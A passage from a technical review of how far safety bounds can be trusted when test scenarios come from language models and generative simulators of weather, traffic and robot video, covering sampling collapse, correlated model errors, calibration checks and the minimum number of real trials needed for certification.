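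The developers of OLMo-2 released a version of the model from each stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could measure the distance at each stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on examples of good answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Each stage builds on the previous one, so these figures do not measure how much damage any stage would do by itself.

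The comparison between base and tuned models may be flawed because the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts included none. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually moved the weights of Qwen2.5 from the base version to the tuned one, and the distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459. Extra training on code, without instructions, did not increase it. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reads the whole distribution over numbers from each network instead of sampling from it, and finds that all 15 usable pairs of models became less uniform after instruction tuning.

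Jang and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. If training rewards one answer at a time, the best strategy is to repeat the answer with the highest reward. Base models avoid some of this damage, but an average distance of about 0.2 would still add about 20 percentage points to a violation bound.

A different kind of training can undo part of the collapse. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, collect 64 responses to the same prompt and give each response the reward

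2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other 63 responses with that outcome).

If the target is 70/30 and a group of 64 responses has 60 A's and four B's, each A has a reward of −0.47 and each B a reward of 0.50, so training makes B more likely. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward before it updates the network, so if all 64 responses are A, their rewards are equal and the update is zero. This training therefore can't correct a collapse as complete as GPT-4o's unless something else first makes the model produce an occasional B.

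Arabi and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. When the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% after, still about eight times the correct value. Across five families of distributions that the model had not seen in training, the median distance fell from 0.589 to 0.376, after subtracting the error that perfect sampling would have. Training on opinion surveys and on draws of coloured balls worked better, removing 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds.

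So far, the method works only for a finite set of outcomes with known target probabilities, and a random-number generator can already draw from such a set exactly. The method will be more useful for scenario generation if it extends to free text, which Arabi and colleagues name as the next step.

Rare outputs may also survive in collapsed models. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published poems. Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, most of them rarely.

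This is encouraging because a longer test can find hazards that are merely rare. However, each model wrote its poems from about 70,000 different prompts, so much of the variety may have come from the prompts. An engineer who sends the same prompt 70,000 times might see far less variety.

### Lists written in one response

Asking for a list of draws removes much of the collapse. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 draws in one response, the average distance from the stated distributions was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for one draw per call. The collapse returned when the list had only one draw.

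The entries in these lists were not independent draws. Lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, and ten lists from separate calls had their entries in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.96. GPT-4o in effect wrote out one fixed list with the right proportions. Gu and colleagues found weaker dependence when they made separate calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro but included all earlier answers in the prompt. The digits were close to uniform, but each answer tended to differ from the previous ones.

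A fixed list of 20 scenarios with the right proportions always includes a common hazard. A hazard with probability 30%, for example, fills six of the places. But a hazard with probability 1% is too rare to fill even one. If the engineers collect 100 lists that all omit it, they have 2,000 scenarios without a violation, and treating these as independent draws gives a bound of 0.34% at β = 0.001.

Separate calls make the lists independent of each other, so the engineers can count lists the same way they count clusters. A hundred lists without a violation give a bound of 6.7% for a scenario picked at random from a new list. Counting lists corrects for the dependence within each list, but the bound applies only to lists that the model writes.

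### Describing the distribution and drawing from it

A more reliable fix is to have the language model write down a distribution and then draw from it with an ordinary random-number generator. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for the probability of each outcome and then drawing 200 times with the numerical library NumPy. The average distance was again 0.03, no more than chance would produce in 200 perfect draws.

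For a drone, the description would be a probabilistic program, a computer program that makes random choices. It might simulate rain on 30% of flights, draw the wind speed from a distribution that depends on whether it rains, and add a sensor fault with probability 1% in rain and 0.1% otherwise. Each run produces a new scenario. The runs are independent once the program is fixed, so the binomial formula gives a valid bound for the program. Engineers can also read the program, correct its probabilities and see which hazards it omits, which they can't do with the weights of a language model.

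The random numbers must come from outside the language model. In another test, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose a number between 0 and 1 and return A if it was below 0.7. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn random numbers supplied in the prompt into draws from standard distributions, though they can fail at more complicated conversions.

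When scenarios are too varied for a program to write, engineers can use a random-number generator to choose the main events and a language model to write the details. In the landing example, the generator would select a gust 30% of the time, and the prompt would then tell the model to include one. Models seem to follow definite instructions like this much better than probabilistic ones. GPT-4o, for example, returned the number 5 in all 200 calls when told to always return it. Gusts would then occur at the right frequency, but the model might still describe nearly the same gust each time.

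The written distribution has not been shown to be right. In the experiments with an error of 0.03, the prompt contained the target, so GPT-4o only had to copy it. In a harder test, the model estimated the share of people who chose each answer to 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The average distance from the real survey results was 0.22. Simulating 100 individual respondents per question increased the distance to 0.46, or to 0.36 when each call also varied the wording and the order of the options. If a scenario program were as inaccurate as the written survey estimates, correcting for that error would raise a bound of 0.1% to about 22%.

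Smaller models can also fail to describe a distribution. Arabi and colleagues found a median distance of 0.71 for the probabilities that their untrained model wrote out, about as bad as for its samples. But the same model could correctly name the distribution and its parameters for most of the common families they tested. It may therefore be safer to ask a model for a library call, such as one for a Poisson distribution with a given mean, than for a table of probabilities.

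A program can also have every individual probability right and still give a wrong bound. Suppose strong wind and icing each occur on 10% of flights, and the drone crashes only when they occur together. A program that treats them as independent produces both on 1% of flights. If half of the icy flights have strong wind, the true crash probability is 5%. Asking for several programs may expose such an assumption, unless the model makes the same one each time. Checks against observed cases are essential because, as Jang and colleagues point out for opinion estimates, nobody can verify a description in advance for a population without real data.

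### Whether predictions from examples imply a posterior

Engineers could try to obtain a posterior without training their own network by putting records of observed flights into a language model's prompt and asking for the next flight. Researchers call this kind of prediction in-context learning, and some have explained it as implicit Bayesian inference. If that were correct, each call would draw from the posterior predictive distribution for some prior over worlds.

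Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property. For observations whose order carries no information, this property requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average when it updates on data drawn from those predictions. Approximate posteriors often violate this coherence requirement.

For example, suppose a language model is given the records of ten test drives, two of which had a skid, and predicts a 20% chance of a skid on the next drive. If the records include one more drive with a skid, it predicts 40%, and if they include one more drive without a skid, it predicts 10%. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the model's original 20% and 80% chances, is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%. This differs from 20%, so no prior can produce all three predictions.

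Falck and colleagues found violations of the property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Shuffling the records before each call removes any effect of their order on the average prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the average will stay the same after new data are added.

The difference matters most when a scenario is a whole world model. If a model's predictions followed Bayes' rule, engineers could use it to extend the record by thousands of drives, generating each from all the earlier ones. The long-run rate of skids in one continuation would be one draw of the skid probability from the posterior, and separate continuations would give independent draws. If the martingale property fails, the rate can drift up or down even though no new drives have been observed.

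The sampling failures give a second reason for doubt. Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 20 examples in the target proportions, 14 As and six Bs for the 70/30 target, before asking for a draw. Under a uniform prior, the posterior predictive probability of B would then be 32%, but GPT-4o's answers were still at a distance of 0.3 from the target, the same as when every answer was A. A call to an instruction-tuned model therefore need not be a draw from a posterior predictive distribution, even with suitable data in the prompt. The result doesn't refute the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because Jang and colleagues asked for a random draw instead of a prediction.

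Even a language model that passed every test would have a prior inherited from its training text, which engineers might not accept.

### Pooling several models

Using several models may cover scenarios that any one of them would leave out, but it helps less if the models make the same mistakes. The available studies measure shared mistakes in answers to questions, where each answer is right or wrong. A single scenario usually can't be judged this way, because the error lies in how often each kind of scenario appears. The results therefore suggest that models may share gaps in their scenarios, but they don't measure those gaps.

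*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak models in a pool with stronger ones may therefore make the pool less diverse.

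Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions show how little averaging a language model's answers can reduce its error. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because repeated calls are independent for any one question but share the model's average error on it. By the design effect, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to only 1.10 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, and 30 answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. In practice, averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%.

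Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that adding more models can't remove such an error. In their theorem, every model answers true-or-false questions with accuracy α. It errs when a Gaussian variable, partly shared with the other models, falls below a threshold. If these variables have correlation ρ, the error of the best possible vote among infinitely many models is

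Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. With α = 80% and ρ = 0.5, the error is 11.7%. With infinitely many models, individual luck averages out, so the majority is wrong exactly when the shared part of the variable is low enough. Real models don't all have the same accuracy and correlation, but a mistake with a common cause will survive any amount of voting.

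Choosing models from different families can lower the correlation between their errors without much reducing how often they make the same error. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations to study how often two models both accept a false claim. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them. For example, if two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept 4% even when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points to that and a correlation of 0.26 adds 4.2, a difference of only 1.6 points. Improving the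 models' accuracy can reduce both the independent part and the part due to correlation.

If language models also judge whether a scenario ended in a violation, a pair of judges may agree that a run was safe when it wasn't. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own answers, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair both accepted were false on three of the datasets. They detect some of these errors by giving each model a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, each must be wrong about at least one, even if we don't know which. The check can't detect cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

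Pooling different models' scenarios can also leave the proportions wrong. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, the less common answer to the 70/30 prompt made up between 0% and 23% of the calls, depending on the model. If the less common answer was always the 30% branch, an equal mixture of the six models would produce that branch about 7% of the time, so a pooled test would include the gust but far too rarely.

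Pooling scenarios from several models is more useful for protecting against one model leaving out a kind of event entirely. Suppose engineers draw 200 scenarios from each of five models and see no violation in the 1,000. At β = 0.001, the bound on the violation probability is 0.7% for the equal mixture of the five models. If one of the five has the right distribution, no event is more than five times as likely under the target as in the mixture, so the bound for the target is 3.4%. The 200 scenarios from the accurate model would have given the same bound on their own, but with the pool the engineers don't need to know which model is accurate. If all five models leave out freezing rain and it occurs under the target, no multiple of the mixture's bound is guaranteed to hold for the target.

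## Generative simulators of weather, traffic and robots

A language model can describe a gust over a town square, but a test of the drone's controller needs the wind speed at every moment, or the images the camera would record. Generative simulators supply such data. They are neural networks trained on recordings of the world to turn random noise into a possible continuation of a given situation, such as the next two weeks of weather or the next ten seconds of traffic.

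### From noise to a trajectory

An autoregressive simulator builds a trajectory step by step and uses each output as part of the next input. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts the weather in steps of six hours. If X^t is the state of the atmosphere after t steps, the model draws it from a distribution that depends on the two states before it. The probability of a whole forecast is therefore

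p(X¹ | X⁰, X⁻¹) × p(X² | X¹, X⁰) × … × p(X^T | X^(T−1), X^(T−2)).

A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. At each step the program draws new Gaussian noise, which slightly alters the network, so the same two input states can lead to many different next states. GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, uses diffusion instead and needs 39 network evaluations for every 12 hours of weather. Video simulators generate frames in similar ways, usually conditioned on an input such as a text prompt or a robot's movements.

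Alet and colleagues generate up to 1,000 forecasts from the same state of the atmosphere. Each forecast uses fresh noise, so the forecasts are independent once the networks and the starting state are fixed. If none of the 1,000 has damaging winds over the drone's depot, the violation bound for one more forecast is 0.7% at β = 0.001. This bound doesn't cover forecasts that start from next week's weather. It also depends on the networks used, and there may be very few of them. FGN, a closely related DeepMind model, combines four networks. If none of the four produces a violation, the bound for a forecast from a newly trained network is 82%.

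Rollouts from a small number of starting states form clusters. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tested their weather and climate simulator on 52 weekly starting dates in 2020, with nine forecasts from each. Suppose that none of these 468 forecasts contained a violation. The bound would be 1.5% for a new forecast from one of the same dates, picked at random. For a forecast from a new date, the engineers would have to count dates rather than forecasts, and the bound would be 12% even if the weeks were independent. This problem is much easier to fix than a shortage of networks, because records of past weather contain thousands of starting dates and the engineers can run one forecast from each.

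### Settings that change the distribution

Most image and video generators have settings that make their outputs look better, and these settings change the sampling distribution. Classifier-free guidance, for example, makes an output match its condition more closely. At each denoising step, the network computes one direction for the sample with the condition and another without it. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) writes the combination as

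ω × (direction with the condition) + (1 − ω) × (direction without it),

where ω is the guidance strength. Setting ω = 1 gives ordinary sampling, while larger values often reduce diversity. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), guidance approximately samples from a sharpened distribution and suppresses its less likely modes. For a scenario x and a condition c, the sharpened density is proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)^ω.

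Suppose that 80% of a generator's training videos show calm weather and 20% show a storm. The condition "delivery flight" fits 40% of the calm videos but only 10% of the stormy ones, because operators rarely fly in storms. Ordinary sampling then puts a storm in 5.9% of delivery flights, but guidance at ω = 3 reduces this to 0.4%. A drone that crashes in every storm would almost never pass a test of 688 ordinary scenarios, but it would pass 7% of the time if the scenarios were guided. Passing would then imply a 1% bound on the crash rate, which is correct for guided scenarios but not for ordinary ones, where the drone crashes in 5.9% of flights.

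The formula only approximates what a guided sampler does. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that, when the target has several modes, guidance early in sampling pulls the samples towards the average of all the modes, and fewer of them reach some parts of the distribution. Near the end, guidance squeezes the samples together within each mode. In a two-dimensional example, *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows guidance removing outliers and concentrating the samples in the centre of the data. This is often what an illustrator wants, but a safety test needs the outliers. If the condition is "storm", however, a high ω makes unmistakable storms more common and borderline ones rarer.

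Lowering the temperature, which for many generators means shrinking the random noise, concentrates the samples around the mode of the learned distribution, according to *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025). If simulated gust speeds have a Gaussian distribution and the drone crashes when a gust is more than three standard deviations above the mean, the probability of a crash is 0.13%. Multiplying the noise by 0.8 reduces that to 0.009%, about a fifteenth, although most of the gusts would look much the same.

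Developers may also score the generated scenarios for plausibility and discard the worst. If they score each scenario separately and apply a fixed threshold, the accepted ones are still independent draws, but from a truncated distribution. Suppose they discard 2% of rollouts and the drone passes in all 6,905 accepted ones. The bound for accepted rollouts is 0.1% at β = 0.001, but for the generator's full output it is 2.1%, since every discarded rollout might have been a crash. The developers can avoid this increase by testing the discarded rollouts too. Keeping the best 100 of every 200 scenarios instead would make them dependent, as does keeping the best members of an ensemble.

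The loss grows if developers retrain a generator on its own filtered output. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove for a Gaussian model that repeated selection towards a fixed ideal shrinks the variance to zero, even when the original real data stay in the training set. They study filters whose reference data cover only part of the real distribution. Such a filter keeps samples that resemble its reference data and removes rare cases that matter elsewhere.

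### Checking forecasts against the weather

Weather is the best field for judging a generative simulator because the real outcome soon follows every forecast. Thousands of these outcomes together can show whether the forecast distributions were right, which a single outcome can't do.

Suppose a simulator generates nine temperatures for tomorrow, and the forecasters sort them from lowest to highest. Tomorrow's real temperature may fall below all nine, above all nine or in one of the eight gaps, so it has ten possible ranks. If it is another draw from the same distribution, each rank has a probability of 10%. A rank histogram counts how often each rank occurs over many forecasts, and it should be flat. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, explain how to read the usual non-flat shapes. A U shape means the real temperature falls outside the generated values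 too often, so the forecasts have too little spread. An arch means they have too much spread, and a slope means they are generally too high or too low.

The spread-to-error ratio is the spread of the forecasts divided by the typical error of their average. As *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) explains, the average of a perfect set of forecasts should be as far from reality as from a randomly chosen forecast. The ratio, corrected for the number of forecasts, should then be 1. A ratio below 1 means the forecasts are overconfident.

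Small departures from a ratio of 1 can matter for rare events. If everything is Gaussian and a violation requires a value three of the simulator's standard deviations above the forecast average, the simulator gives it a probability of 0.13%. The real probability is 0.20% if the ratio is 0.96, and 0.82% if it is 0.8.

Even a ratio of exactly 1 can hide errors that cancel. *Xaurora* (2026) warns that the spread may still not match how the error varies from place to place. Suppose the forecast spread is always 1, while the real standard deviation is 0.5 on half of all days and 1.32 on the other half. The overall ratio is 1, but the real probability of the same violation is 0.58%, more than four times the simulator's estimate. *Xaurora* therefore groups the points on the map by predicted spread and compares spread with error in each group.

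Rank histograms also have limited resolution. With 50 forecasts, the highest rank should occur about 2% of the time. A simulator that never produced the most extreme 0.2% of outcomes, and made the rest of the top 2% correspondingly more common, would have an almost flat histogram, even if the missing outcomes included every storm that could bring the drone down.

### Recent scores

Some recent simulators are close to calibrated for ordinary weather. In tests by McGibbon and colleagues, the ratio was within 4% of 1 in every field from the third day on, and the rank histograms were nearly flat. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports average ratios of 0.96 to 0.97 over ten days for five variables, and 0.92 for temperature near the ground. On the tenth day, 4.6% to 5.2% of outcomes fell in the two outermost bins of the histograms, where 4% is ideal.

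Rain and fine detail seem harder to simulate. *SimCast-S2S* (2026) presents a diffusion model that forecasts rainfall several weeks ahead, and finds U-shaped histograms for both that model and the European weather centre's conventional system. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) uses two diffusion methods to add local detail to coarse climate simulations. The detail looks realistic, but both methods produce too little spread.

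Part of the difficulty comes from the training objective. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths away local extremes. An older version of the simulator by McGibbon and colleagues, trained this way, kept 36% of the fine-scale variation in rainfall. The new version, trained to match distributions, keeps 86% and reproduces how often daily rainfall exceeds 100 millimetres. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives intense rain and storms up to three times the normal weight in training, and its model predicts heavy events better as a result. Such weights can also make heavy rain too common in the forecasts, so they need checking when the model is used for a violation bound.

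A simulator that is well calibrated over days can be poorly calibrated over years. McGibbon and colleagues ran their simulator three times from January 1940 to 2025, starting on three successive days and using the observed sea temperatures. The real annual global temperature was above all three runs far too often, and they conclude that the spread between runs can't yet represent uncertainty about climate. A bound on the probability of an exceptionally hot year would therefore be much less trustworthy than one for an exceptionally hot day next week.

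They also kept carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while the oceans warmed as observed. The simulated warming from 1980 to 2019 fell to about half of the real trend. They consider this physically implausible, because warmer oceans should warm the land anyway, and infer that the network had learned to use carbon dioxide as a shortcut. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the general point that predicting what is likely differs from knowing what would happen if someone changed the conditions. A simulator can pass every test on recorded weather and still respond wrongly to conditions that engineers choose.

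Tropical cyclones are a harder test. Chalumeau and colleagues compared three generative models with the European centre's physics-based forecasts on 178 cyclones. FGN predicted storm positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025. But FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds early in the forecasts, and their rank histograms for each storm's strongest winds were U-shaped. The comparison included only storms that reached hurricane strength, which can make even a calibrated model's forecasts look too weak, since they rightly include the possibility that a storm never develops. However, the physics-based system was evaluated on the same storms and had much less bias.

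WeatherNext Cyclones reduces the wind problem by training on both global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Alet and colleagues report a ratio close to 1 for storm positions at most lead times, and slightly too little spread for storm strength. They also found that 1,000 forecasts were more useful than 50 when a precaution is worth taking even at very low probabilities. With 50 forecasts, the smallest nonzero share is 2%, so a forecaster can hardly tell a 0.1% risk from no risk.

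### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

These scores cover the kinds of storms that were in the models' training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested stronger storms by removing strong cyclones from a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, which predicts a single next state instead of drawing one at random, and produced a range of forecasts by varying the starting state and the trained network.

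Sun and colleagues made four reduced copies of their training data, which covered the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. For the first copy, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For the second, they removed the same amount at random but kept the strong cyclones, to separate the effect of missing storms from the effect of having less data. The other two copies lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on the complete data and five on each copy, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

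The networks trained on strong cyclones predicted the intensification fairly well, but made the storms somewhat too weak. Removing data at random made little difference. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted a rapid fall in pressure only until it approached 988 hectopascals, and then barely any fall below 980. If the forecast began when a storm was already stronger than anything in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. None of their forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures, and the few that reached 970 did so because the simulation was breaking down. But these networks were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so the problem did not show up in the usual scores.

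In all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Hurricane Lee's pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days. Treating these forecasts as independent scenarios would give an upper bound of 2.7%, at β = 0.001, on the probability that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals. Lee became a Category 5 storm in 2023, as almost all the forecasts from the networks trained on complete data had predicted.

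Knowledge of strong tropical cyclones transferred between oceans. Networks trained without these cyclones from only one basin still predicted intensification for every storm they were tested on there, with pressures well below 970 hPa in many cases. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they performed about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Strong storms outside the tropics remained in all the training data but did not help in the same way. Sun and colleagues attribute this to their different physics, since tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour.

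Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found a similar pattern in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought an average of 60 millimetres of rain to the area around the city in 12 hours, while the highest average for that area in the training data was 33. Two of three AI models nevertheless predicted over 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the evidence suggests that the models learned from those. Sun and colleagues found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment because they did not retrain these larger models from scratch without the similar storms, which would have taken too much computing.

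Both studies concern models that make a single prediction. Generative models may not share the limitation, though Sun and colleagues expect that current weather models do. An engineer who wants to know whether a simulator covers freezing rain at the drone's depot should therefore look for comparable freezing rain anywhere in its training data. If there is none, it is safest to assume that a violation bound over the simulator's forecasts leaves out the strongest cases. The bound is also limited to the networks, settings and kinds of starting state used in the test.

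Engineers can also construct storms that have never occurred. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting weather that would send Hurricane Fiona of 2022 towards the east coast of the United States, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. It is a useful test case for a controller or a flood barrier, but it can't be used in the binomial formula, because an optimiser chose it and its probability is unknown.

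### Written and learned traffic

In a conventional driving simulator such as CARLA, engineers specify the scene. To test emergency braking, they might draw the speed of the car in front, how hard it brakes, the density of the fog and the height of the sun from uniform distributions. If the simulator adds no randomness of its own, these parameters determine the whole scenario, so independent draws give independent scenarios. If 688 draws produce no collision, the 1% upper bound on the collision probability under these distributions holds with confidence 1 − β = 99.9% (β = 0.001).

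The engineers can learn more by training a small neural network to predict the smallest gap between the two cars from the parameters. They then draw 688 new scenarios and record the network's largest error, λ. The error in another scenario will exceed λ with a probability of at most 1%, again at β = 0.001, because λ is the only number fitted to these draws. If a verification program proves that the predicted gap is greater than λ for every combination of parameters, then at most 1% of scenarios end in a collision. Direct testing gives the same bound, but the network also shows which parameter values leave the smallest gap. Extra runs near those values can improve the network, but the engineers must not count them among the 688, because they chose them deliberately.

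Uniform distributions seldom match real roads, but engineers know exactly what they sampled from, which makes the mismatch easier to correct. Suppose heavy fog fills 20% of the test draws and 1% of real driving, and the two distributions otherwise agree. Then no scenario is more than about 1.24 times (0.99/0.80) as likely on the road as in the test, so the 1% bound becomes 1.24%. However, a written scene contains only the events its authors thought of.

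A learned simulator can produce behaviour that nobody specified, such as a cyclist who hesitates and turns back. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the developers of GAIA-3, a world model for driving, list evaluating driving systems among its uses. OmniDreams generates what the car's sensors record, while a conventional simulator handles the traffic and physics. With such a hybrid, engineers may still be able to draw the traffic from a distribution they choose and use the learned part only for the images.

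Testers have to infer a fully learned simulator's distribution from its output. A natural measure of realism is the probability that the simulator gives to recorded traffic, but rare events barely affect its average, as with a language model's average loss. Suppose another driver runs a red light in one of 1,000 real scenes, but in only one of 100,000 simulated scenes. The simulator's average log score is only 0.0036 nats worse than a perfect simulator's. If the tested car crashes only when someone runs a red light, the simulator underestimates the probability of a crash by a factor of 100.

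Other road users also react to the car. A cautious automated car may brake where the human drivers in the training data would have continued, so the simulator has to extrapolate how the driver behind responds. A violation bound over generated traffic applies to this car among simulated road users, starting from scenes like those in the test. Unlike the bound for a written scene, it can include surprises, but nobody can read their frequency directly from the simulator.

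### Robots in generated video

A robot policy takes camera images and an instruction and returns movements. Real trials are slow and need people to reset the scene, so developers have begun to test policies in video world models. The world model starts from a real image and generates what the camera would record after each movement. Developers often use a vision-language model to judge whether the task succeeded. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model preserved the ranking of different policies, although it had trouble generating realistic contact with objects.

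Recent studies report high correlations between policies' success rates in generated and real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies in 90 real sessions each and reproduced every session in a world model. The correlation across the six policies was 0.983. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 real and 50 generated trials per policy and found a correlation of 0.877.

A high correlation is enough for choosing the best policy, but it doesn't show that the failure rates are right. If three policies really succeed in 50%, 70% and 90% of trials, and a world model puts them at 75%, 85% and 95%, the correlation is 1 even though the model predicts only half of the failures. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, and recommends using the results mainly to rank policies.

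World models often overestimate how well a robot performs. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality, though each policy had only five real trials per task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a world model may show the gripper lifting an object when the grasp has failed, which is one cause of this bias. It compared world models with a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. A straight line fitted to the baseline models' results predicts that a policy with a 10% success rate in the simulator would have a rate of about 18% in the world model. Training the model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully removed nearly all of the average bias, leaving 0.4 percentage points. But errors in opposite directions cancelled out in that average, and individual success rates were still wrong by an average of 7.1 points,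 down from 12.9. A model with errors that large can't support a claim that a robot fails in at most 1% of trials.

The real trials in these studies are also too few to check small failure rates. At β = 0.001, a policy with no failures in 20 trials could still fail up to 29% of the time, and one with no failures in 90 trials could fail up to 7.4% of the time. A world model might match either experiment perfectly and still miss a failure that occurs in 2% of attempts.

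Some of the agreement may come from how the studies use the policy's actions. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model receives the first image and the whole sequence of actions, so the policy doesn't react to the generated video. If the sequence comes from the real session, it may reveal the outcome, for example when a robot that has dropped an object reaches for it again. A bound over such replays applies only to fixed sequences of actions. To bound the failures of a policy that responds to new images, engineers have to let it choose each action based on the generated images, as *PlayWorld* does.

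A world model's ranking of policies can also depend on technical settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies in five world models. With two denoising steps per prediction instead of ten, the models trained only to reconstruct images ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that a simulator tuned on known policies may also misjudge one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Engineers who train a robot inside a world model can expect this, since training rewards any behaviour that the model wrongly shows succeeding.

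If a policy then completes 688 independent generated trials without a failure, the 1% bound applies to further trials in that world model with the same judge, settings and kinds of starting image. If the model turns half of all failures into successes, the bound for the same trials with a real robot is 2%. Engineers can estimate the fraction of failures turned into successes only by combining the generated trials with real ones.

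## Testing generated scenarios against real cases

Suppose engineers want to certify that the drone's controller violates its specification on at most 0.1% of real flights, with a confidence error β of 0.001. If they assume nothing about how the generator relates to the world, they need 6,905 independent real flights without a violation, however many scenarios they generate.

### The minimum number of real flights

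A comparison of two possible worlds shows why. In world A, the drone never crashes. World B is the same, except that the drone crashes on a share q of flights, slightly more than 0.1%, because of a fault that neither the generator nor any existing record contains. The generator's output has the same distribution in both worlds.

In world B, n real flights all escape the fault with probability (1 − q)^n. When they do, everything the engineers observe has the same distribution as in world A. A method that certifies the controller in world A with probability a therefore certifies it in world B with probability at least

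a(1 − q)^n.

That certificate would be false, so this probability must not exceed β. Since q can be arbitrarily close to 0.1%, n must be at least ln(a/β) / (−ln 0.999). A method that always certifies a perfect controller has a = 1 and needs at least 6,905 flights, the same number the zero-violation formula requires without a generator. A method that certifies a perfect controller only half the time still needs at least 6,212 flights.

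Using simulators more cleverly can't lower this minimum. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a betting game against a hypothesis, such as "the violation probability is at least 0.1%". The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each real trial. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001, so reaching 1,000 is grounds for rejecting it. Simulation results determine the stakes, but only real outcomes change the wealth, so the certificate is valid even if every simulator is wrong, and good simulators make it tighter. In tests on artificial data and real robots, the method narrowed the certified intervals by about 52% on average compared with existing methods. However, the stakes are limited so that the wealth can't become negative, which means a flight without a violation can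 multiply it by at most 1/(1 − 0.001). Reaching 1,000 therefore takes at least 6,905 such flights.

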